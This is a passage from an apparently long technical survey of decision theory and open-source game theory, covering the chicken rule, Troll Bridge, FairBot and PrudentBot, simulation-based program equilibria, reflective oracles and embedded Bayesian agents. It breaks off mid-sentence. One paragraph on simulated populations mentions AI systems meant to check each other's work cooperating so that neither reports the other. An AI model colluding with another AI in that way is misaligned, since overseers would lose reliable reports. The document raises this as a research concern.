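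The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to agents that reason with probabilities. The natural equivalent is to take any act with probability zero, because the agent can't calculate a payoff conditional on such an act. Benson-Tilsen warns that under at least one way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this version may leave the act with an infinitely small but nonzero probability. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats occasional random experiments as the probabilistic counterpart of the rule, because they give the agent some data on acts it would normally avoid.

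### How good are the agent's choices?

*Modal updateless decision theory* restates the proposal in provability logic, which treats □ as an operator with its own rules. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how the two versions correspond. In the usual form, the agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks its acts in order and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes a default act. Starting with the best outcome achieves most of what the chicken rule does.

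*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* sets out two optimality results for this agent. First, for every decision problem of a certain kind, there is an extra axiom, roughly a strong enough assumption that arithmetic is consistent, with which the agent gets the best available outcome. Second, the agent does at least as well as any rival decision theory that the same logic can express, if the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove which act the rival chooses and what the rival gets for it.

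The results assume that the problem is *extensional*, meaning that any two agents that take the same act get the same outcome, and that this can be proved. The axioms also have to suit the problem. For any fixed set of axioms, there is an "evil" extensional problem on which the agent fails because it can't prove which act leads to which outcome. So the theorems show that for each problem, some version of the agent succeeds, but they don't supply one version that succeeds on all of them.

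They also compare the agent with other agents. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that whether this agent would have done better by acting differently is a different question, and proposes a way to answer it. The post counts an act as leading to an outcome if arithmetic proves that the outcome follows from the act and doesn't prove that the agent avoids the act. If every act leads to some outcome in this sense, modal updateless theory picks the act with the best outcome. This result is nearly true by definition, because the agent and the standard for judging it use the same proofs. The post also acknowledges that the standard gives intuitively wrong answers in some worlds.

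### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a case, due mainly to Sam Eisenstat, in which the chicken rule does not help. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

| | Arithmetic consistent | Arithmetic inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

Almost every mathematician believes that arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge is as safe as anything could be. The agent takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove, and it crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10 or 0. Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10". The agent can reason as follows:

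1. Suppose Q is provable, and suppose that I cross.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing pays 10 or 0. But it is also provable that crossing pays −10, and anyone who follows my code can prove that I cross. So arithmetic is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
4. So if Q is provable, Q is true.

By Löb's theorem, Q is provable. The agent proves that crossing pays −10 and staying pays 0, and it stays.

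Demski doesn't blame this agent for not crossing the bridge, because it acts only on what it can prove, and it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. He is troubled that the agent reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent, and is certain the bridge would have exploded when it should have been unsure.

The mistake is more serious when the agent can weigh risks. Suppose its probabilities are consistent with every proof, and it follows the rule that it crosses if its probability of crossing is zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. An agent with confidence c that it would cross for a better reason should value crossing at 10c − 10(1 − c), which is positive whenever c is above 1/2. But suppose Q is provable. Then the agent values crossing at −10 and would cross only because of the rule, so the troll would blow up the bridge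 and Q would be true. Löb's theorem again makes Q provable, so the agent is certain that crossing would end in disaster. The agent would still refuse to cross if the explosion reduced its payoff by only 0.000001, even though a confidence of one in ten million would then be enough to justify crossing.

Experience doesn't reliably fix this either. Demski considers an agent that faces the bridge repeatedly and sometimes acts at random, and a troll that also punishes random crossings. He says one such agent could cross for a long time, collecting 10 nearly every time, until it found the proof and stopped crossing.

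Critics reject the second step. They accept that someone who watched this agent walk onto the bridge should infer that its logic had failed, but deny that the agent should use that inference to decide whether to cross. Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees that sacrificing her queen forces checkmate in four moves. She decides against it because she thinks that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves. Her mistake is to treat the move as evidence that she plays badly, and then to reject the move on that basis. Demski also likens Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion, because in both cases the agent treats its own act as an observation from which to infer what else must be true.

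One commenter defended the agent's reasoning: if I cross, I must have proved that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so I had better not cross. This defence seems fair for the agent that needs proof, but it is a poor one for the probabilistic agent, which could have crossed as a calculated risk. Another commenter questioned the use of Löb's theorem, since a real agent can find only finitely many proofs. Demski answers that the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one.

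An agent without the chicken rule or something like it may be misled by spurious proofs about ordinary choices, but an agent with the rule may be misled by the proof about the bridge. Spurious proofs are a much more common danger, so Demski thinks we can't just drop the rule. We would need another way to block spurious proofs, perhaps a full account of what would follow if a program returned something else.

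### Two ways to avoid impossible suppositions

Jessica Taylor doubts that any such account is possible. She imagines a robot that reads its own source code and does X. It later runs the code and finds that the code always returns X in that situation. If the robot still claims that it could have done Y, it is describing a world in which the same code returns Y. Such a world is contradictory, and reasoning about it soon exposes the contradiction. Taylor offers two alternatives.

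The first is to let the source code depend on the decision rule. If the robot had done Y, its programmers would for some reason have written different code, and the robot would have read that code when it looked. No law of logic has to fail. This also solves the five-and-ten problem without a chicken rule. The spurious proof shows that a particular program takes the five. An agent that supposes it takes the ten is supposing that it runs a different program, so the proof doesn't apply to that case.

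This idea resembles Kocurek's second reading of "my decision algorithm" and raises a similar difficulty, because we have to say which other program the agent would have been, and in what sort of world. Demski objects with the example of an agent that has played many rounds of a game in which going left pays 10 and going right pays 5. To consider going right, the agent must imagine being a program that goes right despite everything it has learned. Such programs may mostly exist in strange worlds where going right pays 100. The agent would then go right and collect 5, and might keep doing so every few rounds. Taylor accepts that these worlds may be odd, but replies that it would be odder still for a program built to maximise its payoff to knowingly choose the smaller one. Her reply gives a reason to prefer her worlds to contradictory ones, but it doesn't show that an agent that consults them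 will choose well.

Her second alternative, *counterfactual nonrealism*, is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Before it chooses, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what follows from each possibility. Afterwards there is only what it did and what it observed. On this view, no fact could settle Leslie and Lewis's disagreement over whether the double would have thrown a stone.

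However, the conditionals stop being useful once someone knows what the agent's code returns, because every statement about the other acts is then trivially true. An observer with more computing power therefore can't use them to judge whether the agent chose well, and two observers who know different amounts will judge it differently. Spurious proofs are still possible, so the agent probably needs the chicken rule and remains exposed to the troll. Demski thinks nonrealists could avoid these problems by treating conditional probability as basic, instead of defining it as a ratio of two other probabilities. The agent could then have sensible beliefs about what follows from an act it is sure it won't take. He claims that such an agent could handle both the bills and the bridge, but it would still need some other source for those beliefs.

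### When the world contains another agent

Slepnev warned that his method works only for an agent reasoning about itself. Suppose my opponent in the prisoner's dilemma is a program that always defects, and I want to know how it would have done by cooperating. I can prove that it doesn't cooperate, so I can prove that cooperating would have given it any payoff I like. If I try the payoffs from best to worst, as modal updateless theory does, I conclude that cooperating would have earned it 3, which is more than a cooperator can get against any opponent. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with a program that always chooses the lowest of three prizes. An agent avoids this error about its own acts by taking any act it proves it won't take, but it can't take an act for another agent. Game theorists need to judge what a player's other acts would have led to when they ask whether the player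 chose rationally.

The chicken rule also creates a problem between agents. It ensures that no one using only the axioms of arithmetic, including the agent itself, can prove which act the agent will avoid. When there are only two acts, this means they can't prove which one it will choose either. An opponent that cooperates only after proving from those axioms that the agent will cooperate must therefore defect. An opponent that also assumes arithmetic is sound may be able to predict the agent, so what the players can learn about each other depends on whose axioms are stronger.

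Löb's theorem also limits how far one agent can rely on another's proofs. Suppose my partner acts only when she has proved that her act is safe. To conclude that whatever she does is safe, I need to know that if she has proved a statement, it is true. If we use the same axioms, I can prove this only for statements I can prove myself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes this kind of obstacle in earlier work on whether agents preserve their properties over time, and turns to agents that maximise expected utility instead.

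An agent can prove everything it needs and still do badly against an opponent who proves nothing. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a person and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the person completely. The person knows only that the agent is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9 and trusts it to adapt. The agent proves that she has written 9, that writing 1 will earn it a dollar, and that writing anything higher will earn it nothing, so it writes 1. She could not have counted on the agent to adapt if it had been unable to predict her.

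The optimality theorems don't cover such opponents, because they assume that only the agent's act matters, not how it reasons. The troll is another such opponent, since its response depends on why the agent crosses. But it is possible to prove how two choices are linked without proving what either choice will be. For example, each twin can prove that they will act alike, while neither can prove what they will do. Löb's theorem can also help two programs cooperate when each searches for a proof that the other will, although it costs the agent five dollars when it chooses alone between two bills.

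## What can two programs that read each other's code establish?

Suppose two people play the standard prisoner's dilemma by each submitting a program that receives the other program's source code and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither person could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. This is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which people choose programs instead of acts.

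Binmore suggested in 1987 that players modelled as programs might exchange code before a game, although he still thought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program for this setting that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz named program equilibrium in 2004. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) recounts this history and calls Howard and McAfee's program CliqueBot.

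Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one person switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, so the one who switched gets at most 1. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium, though so are two programs that always defect. A causal reasoner can accept all this, because the code a person submits physically affects what the other program does.

But if someone adds a comment to one copy of CliqueBot, or rewrites it in another language, the two copies no longer match and both defect. An author could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with, but she would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it.

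### How two FairBots come to cooperate

*FairBot* cooperates if and only if it can prove, in Peano arithmetic, that the other program cooperates with it. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It is less clear what two FairBots do against each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it seems that neither can start. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument.

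Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. As before, □ means "there is a proof of".

1. By the FairBots' code, □B → A and □A → B.
2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
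5. Arithmetic can prove step 4, because the reasoning so far uses only the programs' code and basic facts about proofs.
6. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) explains in words how the proof avoids an endless regress. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, "If the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate." If the programs verified it, they could also verify that they had done so, and therefore that both would cooperate. Verifying that would make them cooperate, so the sentence is true. This reasoning is itself a proof of the sentence, so the programs can verify it.

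The six steps don't require the FairBots to have the same code. They can be written in different programming languages, and can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as those systems share enough arithmetic.

### Why the argument does not also prove defection

The same argument for mutual defection would need arithmetic to prove that if "both defect" is provable, then both defect. But a FairBot defects only when it finds no proof of cooperation, and a proof of defection doesn't guarantee that. If arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove both cooperation and defection, and the FairBots would find the proof of cooperation and cooperate. To rule this out, arithmetic would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. For the same reason, arithmetic can't prove that FairBot defects against any program, even one that always defects.

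The outcome depends on which act requires a proof. Critch and colleagues show this with a reversed FairBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program defects. Two copies that can search long enough defect against each other, even though the program looks more generous than FairBot and never exploits anyone. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Neither argument depends on the payoffs, so Löb's theorem doesn't favour the better outcome. Two FairBots reach it because they are programmed to require a proof before cooperating.

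If FairBot meets the reversed program, which is FairBot with the words "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged throughout, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjectured this, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). The same exchange turns the reversed program back into FairBot, so the two must act oppositely. FairBot is unexploitable, so it must be the one that defects. The argument works only if the exchange leaves the length of every proof unchanged, and Duclaux and colleagues designed their proof system to ensure this.

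### A program that takes advantage of unconditional cooperators

FairBot gets only 2 from a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose *PrudentBot*, which cooperates if and only if it can prove two statements:

- the other program cooperates with PrudentBot;
- the other program defects against a program that always defects.

PrudentBot must prove in Peano arithmetic that the other program cooperates with it. It must also prove that the other program defects against a program that always defects, and for this proof it may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs that assumption for FairBot, because Peano arithmetic alone can't prove that FairBot defects against anyone. Peano arithmetic can prove that a program that always defects will defect. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't also prove that the program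 cooperates, so FairBot defects against it. PrudentBot then only has to prove that FairBot cooperates with it, and the argument for two FairBots applies again. PrudentBot can reason about a copy of itself in the same way.

These are the payoffs to the program named in each row:

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
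| Always cooperates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column because it checks how its opponent would treat another program. Barasz and colleagues prove that some such check is necessary. Suppose a program relies only on what it can prove about how its opponent treats it. If arithmetic proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then arithmetic also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. FairBot is then equivalent, for this program, to an unconditional cooperator, so the program must cooperate with both or with neither.

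Barasz and colleagues use the example of a person with a cold to defend a program that exploits trusting opponents. She is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it won't, so it is technically an unconditional cooperator. She still has no reason to reward it with new hosts. The example is persuasive because people don't care about viruses. Someone who did care about her opponent would have different payoffs and might not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

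### What kind of dependence is this?

Each FairBot's act depends on what can be proved in arithmetic about the other's act. Neither program considers what would happen if it acted differently. Slepnev's earlier agent needed protection from spurious proofs because it had to prove what would follow from acts it never took, whereas FairBot only has to prove what the other program does. But FairBot never compares payoffs, because its author has already decided that mutual cooperation is worthwhile.

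Critch and colleagues also consider programs that do reason about their own acts. One cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". It is unexploitable, and it cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself if it can search long enough. A second defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects", and cooperates otherwise. Critch and colleagues said that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, given a long enough search, it defects against every program.

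The program defects because of a spurious proof. If arithmetic proves that the program defects, then it also proves "if I cooperate, the other program defects", because the "if" part is false. The program responds to that second proof by defecting. So a proof that the program defects would cause it to defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The cooperative program avoids this problem because, although a proof that it defects would also prove its conditional, it would respond by cooperating, much as an agent with the chicken rule does.

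Critch (2016) uses two FairBots to challenge causal decision theory. They run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, so neither answer affects the other. A causal reasoner might therefore say that either FairBot would do better to print "defect". Critch replies that no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it. Each FairBot benefits from cooperating because the other predicts its cooperation from the code before the decision is computed.

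This is a good reason to submit FairBot, but it doesn't settle what the running program should do. If a fault changed the letter on one screen at the last moment, that program's owner would get 3, because the other FairBot would already have found its proof. Hammond and colleagues would call the fault a post-policy intervention and submitting different code a pre-policy one. A causal theorist can therefore recommend submitting FairBot and still say that the printed letter does not affect the other room.

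### Why no program is best against everyone

For any program X, someone can write an opponent that punishes X by cooperating with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues therefore ask whether PrudentBot is at least the best among *modal agents*. A modal agent's acts depend only on what it can prove about how the opponent acts towards it and towards simpler modal agents. It can't respond to irrelevant features of code, so CliqueBot is not one.

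Even among modal agents, Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles. One is that for any two modal agents that ever act differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. The third agent might, for example, cooperate only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector, and so defect against programs that sensibly don't.

Another obstacle is a program that cooperates with anyone who provably cooperates with FairBot. An opponent could exploit this program by cooperating with FairBot's exact code and defecting against everything else. No modal agent can exploit it, because the program acts exactly as FairBot does against every opponent, so a modal agent must treat the two alike.

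The remaining obstacle is a family of FairBots that cooperate only under stronger and stronger assumptions about consistency. Any modal agent that defects against an unconditional defector fails to reach mutual cooperation with at least one of them.

Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is probably good enough against the modal agents people are likely to meet, since nobody has much reason to write these odd opponents. That is plausible, but it depends on a guess about which agents will be playing.

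### How long must the programs search?

FairBot as defined above may search forever. Critch (2016) limits the search to proofs of at most k characters, and FairBot defects if it finds none. Two such FairBots defect if k is too small for any useful proof, but Critch proves that they cooperate for every k above some threshold.

His proof uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A proof about two FairBots with limit k has to mention k, which takes roughly log k digits, and establish facts about other proofs of about length k. If this takes few enough steps, the length of the whole proof grows more slowly than k, so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough. The two programs can differ and have different limits, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and its limit also grows with the length of the other's code.

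Critch thought it reasonable to expect that the work of checking a proof inside the system would grow in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for one specific system, in which the work may grow as the sixteenth power of the length. This is still enough for large k, because any fixed power of log k eventually falls below k. But (log₂ k)¹⁶ doesn't stay below k until k is above 10³², so the bound doesn't guarantee that programs of a practical size will cooperate. The proofs they need may be much shorter than the bound allows.

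Duclaux and colleagues show that a threshold exists but don't calculate it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists the threshold's size as an open problem, along with showing that a step required by Critch's theorem holds for a specific system. Searching through every possible proof in order also takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues suggest using programs that try promising proofs first. If both programs started with the proof of their own cooperation, they would finish almost at once.

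PrudentBot is harder to limit in this way. Barasz and colleagues said all their theorems would hold for bounded programs with the right parameters. Duclaux and colleagues wrote a PrudentBot that uses the same limit k for both its searches, but could not determine whether it cooperates with FairBot or with itself. To cooperate, it has to prove that its opponent's search fails against an unconditional defector. This amounts to proving that arithmetic contains no contradiction of about k characters, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within k characters. If it doesn't, PrudentBot defects against both FairBot and itself. A larger limit for the harder search might solve the problem.

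### Running the other program instead

A program could also run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does. But if two programs each begin by simulating the other, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

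When two of these programs play each other, one simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on until a simulated program cooperates without simulating. Each program above it in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.01, the chain contains 99 simulations on average. An opponent that always defects gets 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02 on average, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld's program is therefore slightly exploitable, but if ε is below 1/2, its opponent still does best by always cooperating.

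Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation is easier to put into practice than proof. It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but another program can still run it.

In his folk theorem, Tennenholtz proved that when programs may inspect each other's code in any way, a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could get by randomising independently, provided each gets at least her minimax payoff. His proof used programs that check for exact copies. Oesterheld's program, which simulates its opponent, can't achieve all of these outcomes, partly because it responds only to the opponent's latest simulated act. With three players it may never finish, because each program would have to simulate two others. Each simulation would then start 2 − 2ε more on average, which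 is more than one if ε is below 1/2.

Having each program simulate one randomly chosen opponent doesn't always help. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 is supposed to punish whichever of players 2 and 3 defects. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected only to punish player 3, so player 1 doesn't know whom to punish.

Their solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many imaginary rounds have already taken place. It then simulates every player in those earlier rounds, giving each simulation the same sequence with the first few numbers removed. Each simulation is closer to the first round than the program that started it, so the simulations eventually end, and each program can determine who defected first. With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain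 any achievable payoffs that give every player more than her minimax payoff.

Without shared random numbers, the same approach still works in games like the standard prisoner's dilemma, where each player's act adds a fixed amount to every payoff. For games in general, Cooper and colleagues prove that the simulation-based programs they study cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Nobody has determined exactly which outcomes these programs can achieve.

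### How much of the code must be visible?

Programs may have only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. They prove that reading code makes no difference if each player can always substitute a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. The only definite outcomes players can then sustain are the Nash equilibria of the original game. For example, if one program can only test another on a few inputs, a player can write a program that passes the tests but defects in the real game.

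Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations with eight programs, in which more successful programs became more common. In one set of simulations, a program cooperated only if it assigned at least 80% probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with under full information. Full cooperation was impossible in equilibrium until the programs' information removed 48% of the uncertainty about who they were facing. From that point on, every simulated population reached full cooperation. The researchers had to assume how a few unresolved match-ups would turn out, and under the opposite assumption there was no single threshold. They are interested in such thresholds because cooperation can be harmful. For example, if AI systems are supposed to check each other's work, mutual cooperation may mean that neither reports the other.

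### When there is more than one agreement to prove

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, FairBot's author has an obvious outcome to aim for. In the café game, both friends want to meet, but the first prefers the west café and the second prefers the east. If each program goes west when it can prove that the other will, they meet there, by the same argument as for two FairBots, and the same argument works for the east café.

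Suppose the first friend prefers the west café, the second prefers the east café, and each writes a program accordingly. The first program goes west if it can prove that the second goes west, and otherwise goes east. The second goes east if it can prove that the first goes east, and otherwise goes west. The second program goes west only if its search for a proof fails, and arithmetic can't prove that the search fails. The first program therefore finds no proof and goes east. The second finds no proof for the same reason and goes west, so each friend sits alone in the café that the other prefers.

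Barasz and colleagues say that programs like FairBot and PrudentBot turn other games into problems of coordination or bargaining, but don't explain how to solve them. Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't help the friends choose either, since both meetings are program equilibria. One friend could settle the matter by fixing her program first, but then the order of moves would decide who gets her way. The problem gets harder with three players, as in Barasz and colleagues' example of three programs that must divide a prize by majority agreement or lose it.

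Writing a program with a fallback aim is also hard. Critch and colleagues add a third act to the prisoner's dilemma, called encroaching, which is more tempting than defection and does more harm. They want a program that aims for joint cooperation, falls back on joint defection, and encroaches only as a last resort. Its search for joint defection has to depend on the failure of its search for joint cooperation, and they leave open how to build such a program from proofs of limited length.

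Levine describes a different approach, by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, for people who would otherwise just tell their programs to play as well as they can. These people can sometimes change their programs' available acts and incentives so that none of the people ends up worse off, without predicting how the programs will play. This could make a failed agreement less harmful for the two friends, but it wouldn't determine which café they should choose.

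## Can agents that predict each other reach consistent beliefs about how they are linked?

Agents that can't read each other's code have to learn about each other from behaviour. If both are learning at once, each is trying to predict an agent whose acts depend on its own predictions.

Suppose two players repeatedly play matching pennies, which the row player wins if the coins match. Each player has a list of *policies* (decision rules for the whole repeated game) that the other might be following, and assigns each policy a probability. At first, both lists contain only "always heads" and "always tails".

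The column player expects his opponent to keep showing whatever she shows first, so his best policy is to show the opposite side from the second round on. That policy isn't on her list. If we add it and she thinks it likely enough, her best policy is to switch sides after the first round, which isn't on his list. If we add that, his best policy may change again, to one that isn't on her list.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this circularity as the core of the *grain-of-truth problem*. An agent's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the way the world, including other agents, really works. The problem is to find a large set of hypotheses that includes the agents who reason with it.

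### What players learn if their lists contain the truth

A player whose prior has a grain of truth will learn to predict well. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, her expected total loss from imperfect predictions is at most 10 bits, however long the game lasts. She would lose 10 bits by giving a probability of 1/2 to each of ten events that were certain to happen. Her opponent's behavior can change during the game, because the true hypothesis can describe an opponent who is also learning.

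In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied this kind of convergence to games that the same players repeat forever, seeing every act and knowing their own payoffs. They assumed that each player follows a policy that is best given her beliefs about the others, and that those beliefs have a grain of truth. They proved that, with a probability as near to 1 as we like, play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

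Kalai and Lehrer's players assume that everyone chooses independently in each round, so a player's prediction of the other's present act doesn't depend on which act she is considering. Once that prediction is accurate, a best response to her beliefs is also a best response to what the other is actually doing, as Nash equilibrium requires. She may stay wrong about how he would react to acts she never takes, but Kalai and Lehrer showed that there is always a Nash equilibrium that produces the same play as theirs.

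Such players can still cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they care about later rounds, because defecting now may cause the other player to retaliate. If they care only about the present round, they defect, because they never treat their present choice as evidence about the other's. This is true even if they are exact copies who have made the same choice in every round so far.

### An oracle for the programs that consult it

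Kalai and Lehrer assumed a grain of truth, which is hard to guarantee for any large set of hypotheses. One example is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program can generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans perfectly. But no program can compute AIXI's choices, so the environments it considers don't include one that contains a second AIXI agent.

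We might give the agents an oracle, like the imaginary device that determines which statements have proofs. But an ordinary oracle answers questions only about programs that don't use it. We would need a stronger oracle to predict agents that use the first one, and an even stronger oracle to predict agents that use the second.

Benja Fallenstein and colleagues avoided this hierarchy in 2015 with *reflective oracles*. An agent can ask a reflective oracle whether a program will output 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program consults the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

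The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. A program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any answer the oracle always gave would be wrong. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Matching pennies has an equilibrium for much the same reason, once the players can randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can answer consistently about all such programs at once.

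We can now let the list contain every program that may consult the oracle. Jan Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that an agent that weighs all these programs and chooses a best policy is itself one of them. It is therefore already on the other agents' lists, so we don't have to keep adding to them.

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle's answers exactly. For some reflective oracles, a program can approach the answers by revising its guesses, but it can't determine when a guess is final. More than one set of answers can also be consistent. In the café game, an oracle could consistently predict that both friends will go east, or that both will go west. The friends' beliefs agree because they consult the same oracle, but the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which café it will predict.

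### Hypotheses that include the agent

The agents so far have hypotheses about everything except themselves, and Meulemans and colleagues call them *decoupled*. Their *embedded Bayesian agents* instead have hypotheses about whole *universes*, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. An embedded agent is therefore uncertain about its own policy as well as the others', and it learns about both from its own actions.

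In a repeated game, let h be the history so far, λ a universe, and w(λ | h, a) the weight the agent gives to that universe after observing h and then doing a. Its probability that the others do b is

ρ(b | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) λ(b | h), summed over all universes λ.

Within each universe, the players choose independently given the history, so λ(b | h) doesn't depend on a. The agent's act affects the prediction only by changing the universes' weights. If the agent cooperates, universes in which it was likely to cooperate gain weight, and the other players may be likely to cooperate in those universes too.

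An *embedded best response* is a policy that maximises expected payoff using these conditional probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues say that the agent acts as if its choice decided which universe it lived in. Because the agent doesn't know which program it is, it doesn't have to suppose that a known program returns an output that program can't return. Taylor's robot avoided the same contradiction by letting its source code depend on its decision.

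The agent must give every act a nonzero probability after every history, because otherwise the calculation would divide by zero. Meulemans and colleagues call this a *grain of uncertainty*. The agent can meet this requirement by giving some probability to a universe in which everything happens at random.

### Three hypotheses about two players

In this example, which is not from their paper, a player in the standard prisoner's dilemma considers three universes and updates the weight she gives each one based on her own act. The last two columns show the weights she would have after cooperating or defecting.

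| Universe | Initial weight | If she cooperates | If she defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both always defect | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both toss independent fair coins | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If she cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so she expects 1.8. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 0.1, so she expects 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.2. She therefore cooperates. A decoupled player with the same initial weights would not change them while comparing her acts, so she would expect him to cooperate with probability 0.5 either way and would defect.

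Now suppose both players cooperate in the first round and she counts only the payoff of the next one. This rules out the universe in which both always defect. The coins had only a 1/4 chance of producing joint cooperation, so the probability of the universe with the coins falls to 1/9, and the universe in which both always cooperate has the other 8/9. If she cooperates again, the other player cooperates with probability 33/34, and she expects about 1.94. If she defects, she must be in the universe with the coins, where the other player cooperates half the time. She then expects 2.0, which is more than she expects from cooperating, so she defects.

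The gap between the two probabilities of cooperation has fallen from 0.8 in the first round to about 0.47, just under the 1/2 she needs. More rounds of cooperation wouldn't help, because her expected payoff from cooperating would approach 2 without reaching it, and she would still expect 2 from defecting.

If the other player is her exact copy, he defects in the second round too, and each gets 1. Both now believe they are tossing coins, so they defect in every later round, each time expecting 2 and getting 1. They lose their belief in the link between them because one round of cooperation has ruled out the only hypothesis under which they would defect together.

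The coins give her prior a grain of uncertainty, but it has no grain of truth, because both players actually cooperate once and then always defect, and none of her three universes generates that. Suppose we add this universe with a weight of 0.1 and scale down the others. In the second round, her defecting is now good evidence that the other player will defect too, so she expects only about 1.18 from it and cooperates, which makes the new hypothesis false. In the third round, the coins are again the only universe in which she could defect, and she defects. As in matching pennies, adding the missing policy has changed the best policy, but here what she failed to predict includes her own policy.

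### A prior that allows for copies

Meulemans and colleagues give an example of how the link can survive. Two identical agents play the standard prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about its payoff in the current round. Each gives weight α to the hypothesis that the other agent has the same policy as it does, whatever that policy is, and weight 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's policy is drawn independently from the same large set. For any history, the set includes policies that fit the history and then always cooperate, and policies that fit it and then always defect. So even after a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation, an agent considering defection still has hypotheses in which its copy defects too.

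If the other agent is a copy, the agent's act settles what the other does. If the other is independent, the agent's act is no evidence at all. The gap is therefore equal to the current weight of the copy hypothesis, and the agent cooperates when that weight is above 1/2. Let mₖ be the prior probability that a policy defects in each of the first k rounds against an opponent who does the same. After k rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has weight

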